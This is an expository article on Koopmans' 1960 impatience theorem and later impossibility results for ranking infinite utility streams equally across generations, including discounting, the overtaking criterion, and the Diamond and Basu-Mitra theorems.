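# Koopmans' impatience theorem and the impossibility of treating generations equally

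## How to compare futures that have no end

Intergenerational equity is the part of welfare economics that deals with ranking futures in which some generations live better than others. One of its basic questions is whether a generation's well-being may count for less because it comes later. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a few simple conditions on the ranking of endless futures imply impatience, a preference for having the better of two periods first. Five years later, Peter Diamond proved that treating generations equally conflicts with other conditions that look just as harmless, and stronger impossibility theorems followed.

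The moral argument for treating generations equally is older. In *Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when people live cannot change the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, so a utilitarian must care as much about posterity as about the living. He allowed one exception for uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly how present acts will affect distant people, or even whether those people will exist. Weighting a generation's well-being by the probability that it will exist is now called extinction discounting. It does not favor earlier people as such, since two generations equally likely to exist get equal weight whenever they live.

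In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. To answer this, he imagined a community that lasts forever. He declined to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) spelled out the principle behind treating generations equally, which philosophers call universalizability, in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*. Under this principle, a moral judgement may treat people differently because of a morally relevant property, such as being richer, but it may not single out individuals. Being further away in time does not seem to be a relevant property. People discount their own futures every day, and Arrow notes that they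 also discount their heirs' welfare when they save for them. But someone who spends now and goes short later bears the consequences, whereas a generation that discounts its successors' well-being leaves the consequences to other people.

### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

Ramsey's objection applies only to discounting well-being. Discounting goods or money is a separate matter, and he was careful to say so: anyone who can lend at a yearly interest rate r will be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, whatever they think about the moral weight of the future. The standard formula, which Arrow also uses, keeps the two kinds of discounting apart:

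r = ρ + θg

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value the later it comes, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per head. θ is the elasticity of marginal utility, so when consumption rises by 1%, the well-being that one more unit brings falls by about θ%. ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, the rate at which well-being is given less weight only because it comes later.

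Suppose θ is 1.5, consumption grows by 2% a year and ρ is zero. Then r is 3%, entirely because later people are expected to be richer and so gain less from an extra unit of goods. If they were expected to be poorer, g would be negative, and a unit of goods could be worth more in the future than today. Arrow regards the term θg as fairly uncontroversial, and the long-running dispute is over ρ.

If ρ is 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts 1.02⁻³⁵, or almost exactly half, as much as an identical life that begins now. A life that begins in 350 years counts about a thousandth as much. These differences come from ρ alone, because the lives are equally good and growth plays no part. Lower rates take longer to have the same effect. At about three-quarters of 1% a year, which Ramsey used as an illustration, well-being a century away counts roughly half as much as well-being now. Public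 policy has not been consistent about discounting. Arrow points out that rules on nuclear waste, which require a very small probability of rupture over ten thousand years, imply practically no discounting, since even a modest rate would give almost no weight to deaths beyond a few hundred years.

### Why the horizon has no end, and why addition then fails

Economists write a future as a utility stream, an endless list of numbers (u₁, u₂, u₃, ...) that gives the well-being of each generation or period in order. Few of them believe that humanity will last for ever, but they use an endless list because nobody knows the last date and any choice would be arbitrary. A plan that stopped in, say, 2500 would also need a rule for how much capital to leave behind.

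The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) that the infinite is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the model. The total remains infinite unless we are certain that the future is finite, and even certainty may not be enough, because a future that is sure to end can have an infinite expected length. In one of his cases, the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown, with every value between 0 and 1% equally likely. There is a one-half chance that the risk lies between 0.5% and 1%, in which case humanity lasts at least 100 years on average, and this adds at least 50 years to the expected duration. There is a one-quarter chance that the risk lies between 0.25% and 0.5%, with an average duration of at least 200 years, which adds at least 50 more. Each further halving of the risk adds at least another 50 years, and the halvings never stop, so the expected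 duration is infinite. The argument depends on taking seriously risks arbitrarily close to zero. Someone confident that the yearly risk will never fall below some fixed level above zero gets a finite expectation.

When the number of generations is finite, the natural way to treat them equally is to add up their well-being. This fails when the generations never end. The streams of well-being (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both sum to infinity, so addition ranks them equally, although every generation is better off in the second. The long-run average ranks the second stream higher, but it ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...) equally, even though the first generation is worse off in (0, 1, 1, ...).

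Discounting well-being makes these sums finite. If ρ is 2% and the first generation has full weight, (1, 1, 1, ...) adds up to 51 and (2, 2, 2, ...) to 102. Ord observes that this convenience is one of the standard motives for pure time preference, and that it has nothing to do with whether later people matter less.

Ramsey assumed that there is a highest obtainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss. Instead of adding up well-being, he added up how far each period falls short of bliss. Let bliss be 8. The stream (5, 7, 8, 8, ...) has a total shortfall of 3 + 1 = 4, and (6, 6, 7, 8, 8, ...) has one of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the first is better, without any discounting. The method only works for streams that reach bliss or approach it fast enough. The shortfalls of (7, 7, 7, ...) and (6, 6, 6, ...) are both infinite, so the method cannot rank them. In *Study week on the econometric approach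 to development planning*, Koopmans later described Ramsey's device as defining a timing-neutral measure on an eligible set of paths and leaving out the rest as clearly inferior.

### Conditions on a ranking

Rather than test one formula after another, theorists list conditions that a good ranking should satisfy and ask which of them can hold together.

Finite anonymity expresses equal treatment by requiring that a stream stay equally good when two generations swap levels of well-being, so (5, 1, 3, 3, ...) is as good as (1, 5, 3, 3, ...). An impatient ranking violates this condition because it puts the first stream higher. The condition also covers any reordering of finitely many generations, since repeated swaps can produce it.

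Under strong Pareto, one stream is better than another if some generation gains and none loses, so (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). This condition also explains why anonymity covers only finite reshufflings. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) contains infinitely many ones and zeros, so an infinite reshuffling can turn it into (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Extending anonymity to infinite reshufflings would make the two streams equally good. But generation one is better off in the first stream and every other generation is equally well off in both, so strong Pareto makes the first stream better.

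A complete ordering ranks every pair of streams consistently, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Strong Pareto alone does not give a complete ordering. For example, it does not rank (2, 0, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, ...), because the first generation is better off in one stream and the second generation is better off in the other. Judging streams by their first generation alone would give a complete ordering, but a very bad one, because it would ignore every later generation.

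A social welfare function goes further and gives each stream one real number, higher for better streams. If each generation has half the weight of the one before, the discounted sum gives (1, 1, 1, ...) the number 2 and (2, 2, 2, ...) the number 4. Any such function produces a complete ordering, because any two real numbers can be compared. But some complete orderings do not come from any social welfare function. One example ranks streams as a dictionary ranks words, by the first generation, then by the second in case of a tie, and so on. If well-being varies on a continuous scale, no assignment of single real numbers can reproduce this ranking.

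Continuity, finally, requires that small changes in a stream cannot make its ranking jump. If x is better than y, then streams close enough to x must be better than y too, and x must be better than streams close enough to y. What counts as "close" is fairly uncontroversial for a short list of numbers but open to much dispute for an endless one. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) quotes the economist Svensson's remark that a continuity assumption here also "reflects a value judgement".

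Two measures of distance matter most. The sup metric is the largest gap between two streams in any one period (strictly, the smallest number that no gap exceeds). By this measure, (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1.01, 1.01, 1.01, ...) lie 0.01 apart. A stream that gives one unit to a single generation and nothing to the others, such as (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, ...) or (0, 0, 1, ...), lies at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...), however late the unit arrives.

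The product topology measures closeness period by period. A sequence of streams approaches a limit if the number in each fixed period approaches the limit's number for that period. The migrating unit therefore approaches (0, 0, 0, ...), because each period holds a zero once the unit has moved past it. Suppose a ranking puts (0.01, 0, 0, ...) above the stream of zeros. Continuity in the product topology then forces it to put that tiny immediate benefit above a full unit, or even a million units, arriving late enough. Andrade and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of ways to measure closeness, the product topology is the finest, meaning the one that draws the most distinctions between streams, under which every continuous ranking eventually disregards all sufficiently remote generations.

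So anyone who derives discounting from continuity in the product topology has assumed most of the conclusion. The sup metric is a fairer starting point. If the largest gap between two streams shrinks to zero, the gap in every period does too, but the migrating unit shows that the reverse can fail, so continuity in the sup metric is the weaker requirement. It does not impose patience either, since Koopmans' discounted sum is also continuous in the sup metric, as Andrade and colleagues note.

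### The overtaking criterion

In 1965 Atsumi and von Weizsäcker each proposed a way to compare endless streams without discounting them and without taking infinite sums. The overtaking criterion looks only at running totals. One stream is better than another if its running total stays ahead from some date on. In symbols, x is better than y if there is a date T such that, for every later date t,

x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₜ > y₁ + y₂ + ... + yₜ.

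After t periods, (2, 2, 2, ...) has accumulated 2t and (1, 1, 1, ...) only t, so the criterion ranks the first stream higher. It also ranks (0, 1, 1, ...) below (1, 1, 1, ...), because the loss to one generation keeps the total one unit lower in every period. Strong Pareto therefore holds. Finite anonymity also holds if streams whose totals coincide from some date on count as equally good, because swapping two generations leaves the totals unchanged once both have passed.

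The criterion is not continuous, even in the sup metric. It ranks (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, ...) above (1, 0, 0, ...), because the first stream's running total passes 1 after a hundred periods and stays ahead. The same holds for any smaller positive number in place of 0.01, though the crossing comes later. As that number approaches zero, the streams converge to (0, 0, 0, ...), which the criterion ranks below (1, 0, 0, ...), so the ranking reverses at the limit.

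Nor is it complete. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, discuss two streams whose running totals keep drawing level:

| Running total after period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first stream leads in every odd period and loses its lead in every even one, so neither total stays ahead. A looser version of the criterion, called catching up, requires only that a stream never fall behind after some date and that it lead again and again, so it ranks the first stream higher. Asheim and colleagues object that this ranking depends on the order in which the periods are listed. It reverses if we swap the odd and even periods in both streams.

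Calling the two streams equally good creates a different problem. Put a zero in front of each. The first becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which by assumption is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The second becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which strong Pareto ranks below (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Adding the same opening period to both streams would then break the tie between them. Asheim and colleagues prefer to leave the pair unranked. They accept such gaps partly because the later impossibility theorems rule out any explicit rule that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto and compares every pair, and partly because an incomplete ranking can still narrow a set of feasible futures down to a few.

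## Koopmans' 1960 theorem

Koopmans began by studying a single consumer rather than a society. Economists had long followed the Austrian theorist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk in supposing that people prefer to have satisfactions sooner, and Koopmans wanted to define this impatience precisely. He looked for conditions on a consumer's preferences that would make such a definition possible, and he gave the consumer an endless future to avoid the complications of ageing and death. He was surprised to find that these conditions, with the continuity condition slightly strengthened, implied that the consumer is impatient over at least part of the range of possible futures.

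HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, an online guide to the theorem, replaces the consumer with a social planner who ranks futures for all generations. The mathematics stays the same, but the postulates then need a moral defence, unlike a consumer's tastes.

### The five postulates

Koopmans ranks consumption programs, which are infinite lists (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) of what the consumer gets in each period. A program can also be written (x₁, x′), where x′ is the remainder (x₂, x₃, ...). A function U assigns each program a number, with higher numbers for better programs. If the periods are generations, U is a social welfare function.

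**Continuity.** If U(x) lies strictly between two numbers, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every program within δ of x in the sup metric also has a utility between them. The same δ must work for every program exactly as good as x, which makes the postulate slightly stronger than ordinary continuity. The postulate rules out jumps like those of the overtaking criterion.

**Sensitivity** requires that U(x₁, x′) > U(y₁, x′) for some x₁, y₁ and x′. This rules out rankings such as the long-run average, under which a change in the first period never matters. It is much weaker than strong Pareto because one such example is enough to satisfy it.

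**Non-complementarity.** This postulate has two halves:

- 3a: if U(x₁, x′) ≥ U(y₁, x′), then U(x₁, y′) ≥ U(y₁, y′).
- 3b: if U(x₁, x′) ≥ U(x₁, y′), then U(y₁, x′) ≥ U(y₁, y′).

Under Postulate 3a, someone who prefers fish to meat today must prefer it whatever tomorrow's dinner is. Under Postulate 3b, today's dinner cannot change how that person ranks later dinners. Together, the two postulates rule out habits and a taste for variety from one period to the next.

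The **stationarity** postulate requires that, for some x₁, U(x₁, x′) ≥ U(x₁, y′) if and only if U(x′) ≥ U(y′). Combined with postulate 3b, this holds for every x₁, which is the condition later authors call stationarity. In HET Website's example, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. The postulate rules out being impatient about the near future and patient about the distant one.

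There is a best program b and a worst program w, so that U(w) ≤ U(x) ≤ U(b) for every program x. This rules out well-being that can rise or fall without limit.

### From the postulates to impatience

By 3a, the ranking of first periods does not depend on the remainder, so a one-period utility function u(x₁) can represent it. By 3b and stationarity, the remainder matters only through its own rank, which U(x′) already measures. The utility of a program therefore depends on two numbers:

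U(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, ...))

The function V, called the aggregator, increases in both of its arguments. The formula is recursive, since the same rule breaks U(x₂, x₃, ...) down into u(x₂) and U(x₃, x₄, ...). In *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, Beals and Koopmans (1967) used this form to study economic growth.

The recursion supplies the definition that Koopmans was looking for. Let the first two periods have utilities u₁ and u₂, with u₁ > u₂, and let U₃ be the utility of everything after them. The consumer is impatient if

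V(u₁, V(u₂, U₃)) > V(u₂, V(u₁, U₃)),

so that having the better period first is preferable when nothing else changes.

A short argument shows how impatience arises. If each program is written as its list of one-period utilities, impatience requires (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) to be better than (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...). The second program is worse than a constant 1 and better than a constant 0, so by continuity it is exactly as good as some constant program (c, c, c, ...) with c below 1. Putting a 1 in front of both of these equally good programs gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, c, c, c, ...), which are equally good by stationarity. But (1, c, c, c, ...) is better than (c, c, c, c, ...), because its first period is better and the rest is the same. So (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (c, c, c, c, ...), and therefore better than (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...).

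Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, note that this case, in which the future continues at the better of the two levels, falls under part (a) of Koopmans' main theorem. A similar argument works if the future continues at the worse level. For other continuations, the result can depend on the shape of V, and Koopmans claims impatience only for "certain broad classes of programs". This still rules out equal treatment, because finite anonymity fails if even one swap makes a difference. Koopmans summed up the finding in 1965 by saying that no utility function of all consumption paths is neutral about timing and also satisfies the other postulates.

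The five postulates also do not imply a constant discount rate. In the recursive form, the discount factor is the rate at which U rises with the utility of the remainder. Koopmans observes that even among programs that stay at one level forever, the discount factor may increase or decrease with that level. A rich society could therefore be more or less patient than a poor one.

### The discounted sum

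To get the familiar sum, Koopmans needs a stronger independence postulate, 3′. Its main addition, 3′a, is that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on anything later. If (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂) before one common remainder, it must be so before every other. Stationarity extends this independence to each later pair of neighbouring periods, and a standard theorem then turns the ranking into a sum of one term per period. Stationarity also makes the weight shrink or grow by the same factor β from each period to the next. On a suitable scale,

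U(x₁, x′) = u(x₁) + βU(x′).

The factor β is positive, because a better remainder makes a program better. To see that it is below 1, consider the best program. It must have the best possible first period, and its remainder must be the best program again, so Umax = umax + βUmax. In the same way, Umin = umin + βUmin. Subtracting gives

(1 − β)(Umax − Umin) = umax − umin.

By sensitivity, the right-hand side is positive. The range of U is positive too, so 1 − β must be positive.

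Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and U from 0 to 10. Then (1 − β) × 10 = 1, so β = 0.9. Consider two programs whose first two one-period utilities are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and which are identical afterward, with a remainder whose utility is 5. The first program has utility 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, and the second has 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95. The difference is 0.1 for any common remainder.

The rate of pure time preference, ρ, is defined by β = 1/(1 + ρ), so a β of 0.9 corresponds to a ρ of about 11% per period. If U instead ran from 0 to 1,000, β would be 0.999 and ρ about 0.1%. β can be arbitrarily close to 1 but not equal to it, because the range of U would then have to be infinite. The theorem therefore rules out a ρ of zero but gives no reason to choose 2% over a millionth of 1%.

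*Stationary Utility and Time Perspective*, by Diamond, Koopmans and Williamson (1962, published in *Econometrica* in 1964), is about a related idea. Time perspective means that the utility difference between two programs shrinks when both are postponed by the same opening period. In the additive case, each postponement multiplies the difference by β, so with β = 0.9 a difference of 1 falls to about 0.35 after ten postponements. HET Website treats this shrinkage as intuitive, because two programs with a common first period are less different, and derives impatience from it. This is backwards, because adding a common period to two finite lists leaves the difference between their undiscounted totals unchanged. Someone who values all periods equally has no reason to accept that postponement shrinks differences, and the other postulates are needed to force the conclusion.

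### Well-being without an upper limit

The derivation of β relies on the existence of a best and a worst program. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, describe a ranking without them. It covers programs that eventually become constant, and gives each period more weight than the one before. The ranking satisfies stationarity, sensitivity and independence, but its continuity condition is weaker than Koopmans' because it applies only among programs that are constant after the same date. Under this ranking, a consumer prefers cake to bread on any finite number of days, but prefers bread forever to cake forever. No program is best, because delaying the switch from cake to bread is always an improvement.

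Koopmans hoped to extend his result to unlimited well-being by dropping the postulate of best and worst programs. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that this fails, because the rest of his framework still puts a ceiling on one-period utility. Suppose the programs are streams of money, more money is always better, and U takes every value in some interval. Programs with an infinite discounted sum must all rank above those with a finite one. There is no best program with a finite sum, since a little more money in the first period would improve it, and no worst program with an infinite sum, since a little less money in some period would make it worse. The values of U for finite sums would then fill a lower part of the interval with no largest value, and those for infinite sums an upper part with no smallest value. The number at the boundary would belong to neither part, but U takes every value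 in the interval, so no program can have an infinite sum. It follows that u has a ceiling, because otherwise we could construct a program with an infinite sum by making u grow faster than the powers of β shrink.

Bleichrodt and colleagues fix this by ranking only programs with a finite discounted sum of utility. If β is 0.9 and utility grows by 5% per period, each term of the sum is 0.945 times the previous one, so the total is finite. At 12% growth the factor is 1.008 and the total is infinite. To identify these programs without mentioning utility, they require each program to be as good as some constant one. They also require tail robustness, which means that a program better than a constant level must stay better when that level replaces everything after a sufficiently late date. Similarly, a program worse than a constant level must stay worse.

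The repaired theorem covers growing economies, but it is no stronger as a moral argument than before. It assumes tail robustness, which means that the sufficiently remote future has little effect on any comparison. Defenders of equal treatment have no reason to accept that assumption.

### Should trade-offs ignore later generations?

Critics of postulate 3′a point out that a fair compromise between two generations may depend on how well off everyone else is. Consider these four streams:

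| | First stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| Rich future | (2, 6, 9, 9, 9, ...) | (3, 3, 9, 9, 9, ...) |
| Poor future | (2, 6, 3, 3, 3, ...) | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, ...) |

In each row, the first generation can give up one unit so that the second gains three. With a rich future, the sacrifice moves well-being between the two worst-off generations, and the large gain may justify it. With a poor future, it makes the worst-off generation even poorer to help one that would become the best-off. It seems reasonable to favor the first stream in the top row and the second stream in the bottom row, but 3′a rules out that combination.

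Sustainable recursive social welfare functions allow it. They keep stationarity and a recursive structure, but they count the present generation's well-being only if the future is better off. In the simplest version, which Asheim and colleagues discuss, let u be the utility of the present generation and W′ the value of the future after it. The value of the whole stream is

(1 − β)u + βW′ if u is below W′, and W′ otherwise.

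If β = 0.9 and the numbers in the table are utilities, the streams in the top row have values of 8.03 and about 7.86, and those in the bottom row have values of 2.9 and 3. The ranking therefore reverses, as the critics wanted. In a standard model of a renewable resource that starts at or above its best sustainable level, maximizing such a function keeps the stock from falling below that level, whereas heavy enough discounting would run it down.

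Strong Pareto fails, because the stream (5, 3, 3, 3, ...) is ranked equal to (3, 3, 3, 3, ...) even though the first generation gains and nobody loses. Anyone who thinks every gain counts will find this hard to accept.

### Stationarity and the far future

Asheim and colleagues' own objection is to stationarity. If the present always has some influence, and the same rule applies again after each common opening period, later generations have less and less influence. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) named this result dictatorship of the present. Whenever one stream is better than another, there is a date after which no change to either stream can reverse the ranking.

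If β is 0.9, a constant stream of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranks above a constant stream of 0.5. It still ranks higher if everyone after the first 23 periods has the worst possible life in the first stream and the best possible life in the second. A lower rate of pure time preference only delays this cutoff. With β = 0.999, it comes after about 2,400 periods. "Dictatorship" is a strong word for this priority of earlier generations, because the cutoff depends on the two streams and every generation matters in some comparisons.

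Asheim and colleagues prove that the problem arises even without adding up utilities. Any social welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto, stationarity and continuity in the sup metric makes the present a dictator, at least when it compares streams that settle towards a limit. Putting a period at 0.6 in front of the worst possible future raises the stream's value, and so does each further period at 0.6. Stationarity makes every addition the same operation, so by continuity the value approaches a level that the operation leaves unchanged. The only such level is the value of a constant 0.6. By the same reasoning, enough periods at 0.5 bring the value of even the best possible future down towards that of a constant 0.5. The sup metric therefore makes the far future fade when combined with stationarity and strong Pareto, though it does not do so by itself.

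Chichilnisky's own rule avoids this problem by dropping stationarity. It takes a weighted average of discounted well-being and the level that well-being approaches in the long run. It also avoids dictatorship of the future, under which only the distant end of a stream would matter. If the two parts have equal weight, β = 0.9, and the discounted part is scaled so that a constant stream keeps its own level, then (100, 0, 0, ...) scores 5 and a constant stream of 4.8 scores 4.8. Adding a zero to the front of each changes the scores to 4.5 and 4.56. The ranking reverses because the delay lowers the discounted part of each score but not the long-run part.

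Stationarity also conflicts with finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no social welfare function satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity, so to test this conflict, Asheim and colleagues require only that a constant stream become worse when the first generation's well-being falls. Even with this weaker requirement and very little continuity, stationarity rules out equal treatment. Without stationarity, equal treatment is possible, for instance under rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives more weight to worse-off generations regardless of when they live. It works like ordinary discounting if well-being never declines over time, but it protects later generations if they are poorer.

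These results do not show that stationarity alone causes impatience. Undiscounted rankings such as the overtaking criterion satisfy stationarity, finite anonymity and strong Pareto, but no social welfare function represents them. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, also found a conflict with equal treatment without assuming stationarity.

### Stationarity and consistency over time

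Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance are separate conditions. The usual defence of stationarity, that a planner without it will make plans and then abandon them, confuses the three. Stationarity concerns rankings made at a single date. Time consistency requires that a plan preferred today remain preferred when its later stages arrive. Time invariance requires the planner to use the same ranking at every date, counting periods from the present. Any two of these conditions imply the third, so a planner without stationarity can still be consistent if the ranking changes with the date.

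Extinction discounting shows how this can happen. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction after each of the next two generations, and none after that. The weights are then 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.81, and so on. The planner prefers one unit for the first generation to 1.05 for the second, but prefers 1.05 for the fourth to one unit for the third, so stationarity fails. If humanity survives to the third generation, the weights from then on are all 1, and the planner still prefers 1.05 for the fourth. The planner keeps to the plan because learning that humanity survived changes the weights as expected.

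For some other rankings, consistency has unappealing implications. Maximin, for example, ranks streams by their worst-off generation. To remain consistent, it must count past generations, so after one terrible famine, all futures in which nobody suffers as much are ranked equally.

Asheim and colleagues would rather accept time inconsistency than give up on equity. They think time inconsistency is not irrational if the planner foresees it and chooses the best plan that later planners will actually follow. In a model of saving based on Ramsey's, Chichilnisky's rule has no best plan, because a plan can always be improved by putting off concern for the infinite future a little longer, but never by putting it off for ever. If each generation's saving depends only on the capital it inherits, one possible outcome is ordinary discounting, since no single generation can change the long run. In better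 outcomes, each generation preserves a larger stock of capital as long as all its predecessors have done so.

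## Diamond's theorem and the stronger results that followed

Koopmans' proof depends on stationarity, so a defender of equal treatment can reject that condition and keep the others. This does not avoid Diamond's 1965 theorem, which does not assume stationarity. The theorem states that when each generation's well-being lies between 0 and 1, no complete ordering of streams satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity in the sup metric. Diamond attributed the result to the economist Menahem Yaari, as Lauwers (2014) notes in the survey *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*.

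### The proof for the product topology

Diamond studied both the product topology and the sup metric. The conflict is easier to prove for the product topology. In the stream (1, 0, 0, ...), the first generation gets one unit of well-being and every other generation gets nothing. By finite anonymity, this stream is as good as (0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, ...) and so on, however late the unit arrives. In the product topology, these streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...), which strong Pareto ranks below (1, 0, 0, ...). By continuity, (1, 0, 0, ...) must then be better than every stream close enough to (0, 0, 0, ...), including those in which the unit arrives late enough. This contradicts finite anonymity, by which those streams are as good as (1, 0, 0, ...).

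This version has little moral significance, because continuity in the product topology already implies neglect of the far future. Andrade and colleagues show that this holds even if compensation grows with the delay. Suppose a ranking puts a constant 3 above a constant 2, and we add to the constant 2 a permanent bonus that starts after n periods. Even if the bonus doubles with each period of delay, a ranking that is continuous in the product topology must put the constant 3 on top once the delay is long enough. Someone who discounts with β = 0.9 would choose the bonus, since it grows faster than its weight shrinks. This kind of continuity can therefore rule out even ordinary discounting when well-being has no upper limit. Economists use the product topology partly for convenience, because it guarantees that a continuous ranking has a best plan within a budget.

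### The proof for the sup metric

In the sup metric, a late unit never gets any closer to nothing, so the proof needs a different stream:

u = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, ...)

The stream u consists of blocks, numbered from k = 0, and block k rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/2ᵏ. Let v be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. Strong Pareto ranks v above u. The proof reorders finitely many generations of u to bring it as close to v as we like.

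Take k = 2. Swap the first 0 in u with the 1 that ends block 2. The first generation now has 1, as in v, but the block reads 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 0. Sorting it from lowest to highest gives the following comparison:

| Generation | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Reordered u | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Gap | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All other generations have the same well-being in both streams, so the streams are 1/4 apart. The same procedure with block k brings them within 1/2ᵏ of each other, which is less than a thousandth for k = 10. By finite anonymity, every reordered stream is as good as u. But by continuity, the reordered streams close enough to v must be better than u, which is a contradiction.

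The first generation gains one unit, and an equal loss is spread over 2ᵏ later generations, which lose 1/2ᵏ each, so the total does not change. The sup metric measures only the largest individual loss, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

The argument does not assume completeness, so continuity still fails if some pairs of streams are left unranked. It does require that well-being can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. If well-being comes only in whole units, any two different streams are at least 1 apart in the sup metric, so every ranking is trivially continuous.

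### Why no single number works

Lauwers considers continuity a rather technical condition compared with strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and one that theorists can manipulate by changing the measure of distance. Basu and Mitra dropped it in 2003 and showed that even a discontinuous social welfare function cannot satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

Their proof needs only two levels of well-being, 0 and 1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, for instance 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and assign one to each generation. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives 1 to every generation whose fraction is below p and 0 to the rest. Let y(p) be the same stream with its earliest 0 raised to 1. The table shows the first nine generations.

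| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose W is a social welfare function that satisfies both conditions. Strong Pareto implies that W(y(p)) is higher than W(x(p)), so each p has its own interval of real numbers between the two values.

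These intervals cannot overlap. By anonymity, swapping generations 1 and 2 in y(0.3) leaves it equally good. Every generation has at least as much in x(0.45) as in this swapped stream, and generation 7 has more, as do infinitely many later generations whose fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.45. So W(x(0.45)) is higher than W(y(0.3)), and the whole interval for 0.45 lies above the interval for 0.3. The same reasoning works for any two values of p, because infinitely many fractions lie between them.

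Every interval contains a fraction, and separate intervals contain different ones. So if W existed, there would be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But we can list all the fractions one after another, and no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1, so W cannot exist.

For complete orderings, this result is stronger than Diamond's. Lauwers points out that a complete ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous in the sup metric always has a social welfare function. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore rules out such an ordering too.

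### Counting fewer gains

Strong Pareto requires a stream to rank higher if even one generation gains and none loses. Weak Pareto requires this only if every generation gains; if none loses, the stream must rank at least as high. Suppose well-being comes in whole numbers from 0 upwards, and score each stream by its worst-off generation, so that (3, 3, 3, ...) scores 3 and (2, 5, 5, ...) scores 2. This social welfare function satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. But it ranks (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) and (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) equally, although infinitely many generations are better off in the first.

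The rule fails on a continuous scale. Every generation is better off in (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) than in (0, 0, 0, ...), but no generation is the worst off, because the levels keep falling toward 0. If we score the stream by that limit, it ties with the stream of all zeros. Fleurbaey and Michel proved in 2003 that on such a scale, weak Pareto and finite anonymity also conflict with continuity in the sup metric.

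*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2026) weakens the condition further. Under this version, a stream must rank higher if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. The long-run average meets this requirement, along with finite anonymity and continuity. If we scale the discounted utilitarian sum so that a constant stream keeps its own level, the sum approaches the long-run average as β approaches 1, whenever that average exists.

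Nakamura describes this as a slight weakening of Pareto, but it has large consequences. Losses to the first million generations don't affect the long-run average, so any permanent gain afterward, however small, outweighs them. Some streams also have no long-run average. If a stream alternates between runs of ones and runs of zeros, each twice as long as the last, its average swings forever between about one-third and two-thirds.

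### A complete ordering that nobody can describe

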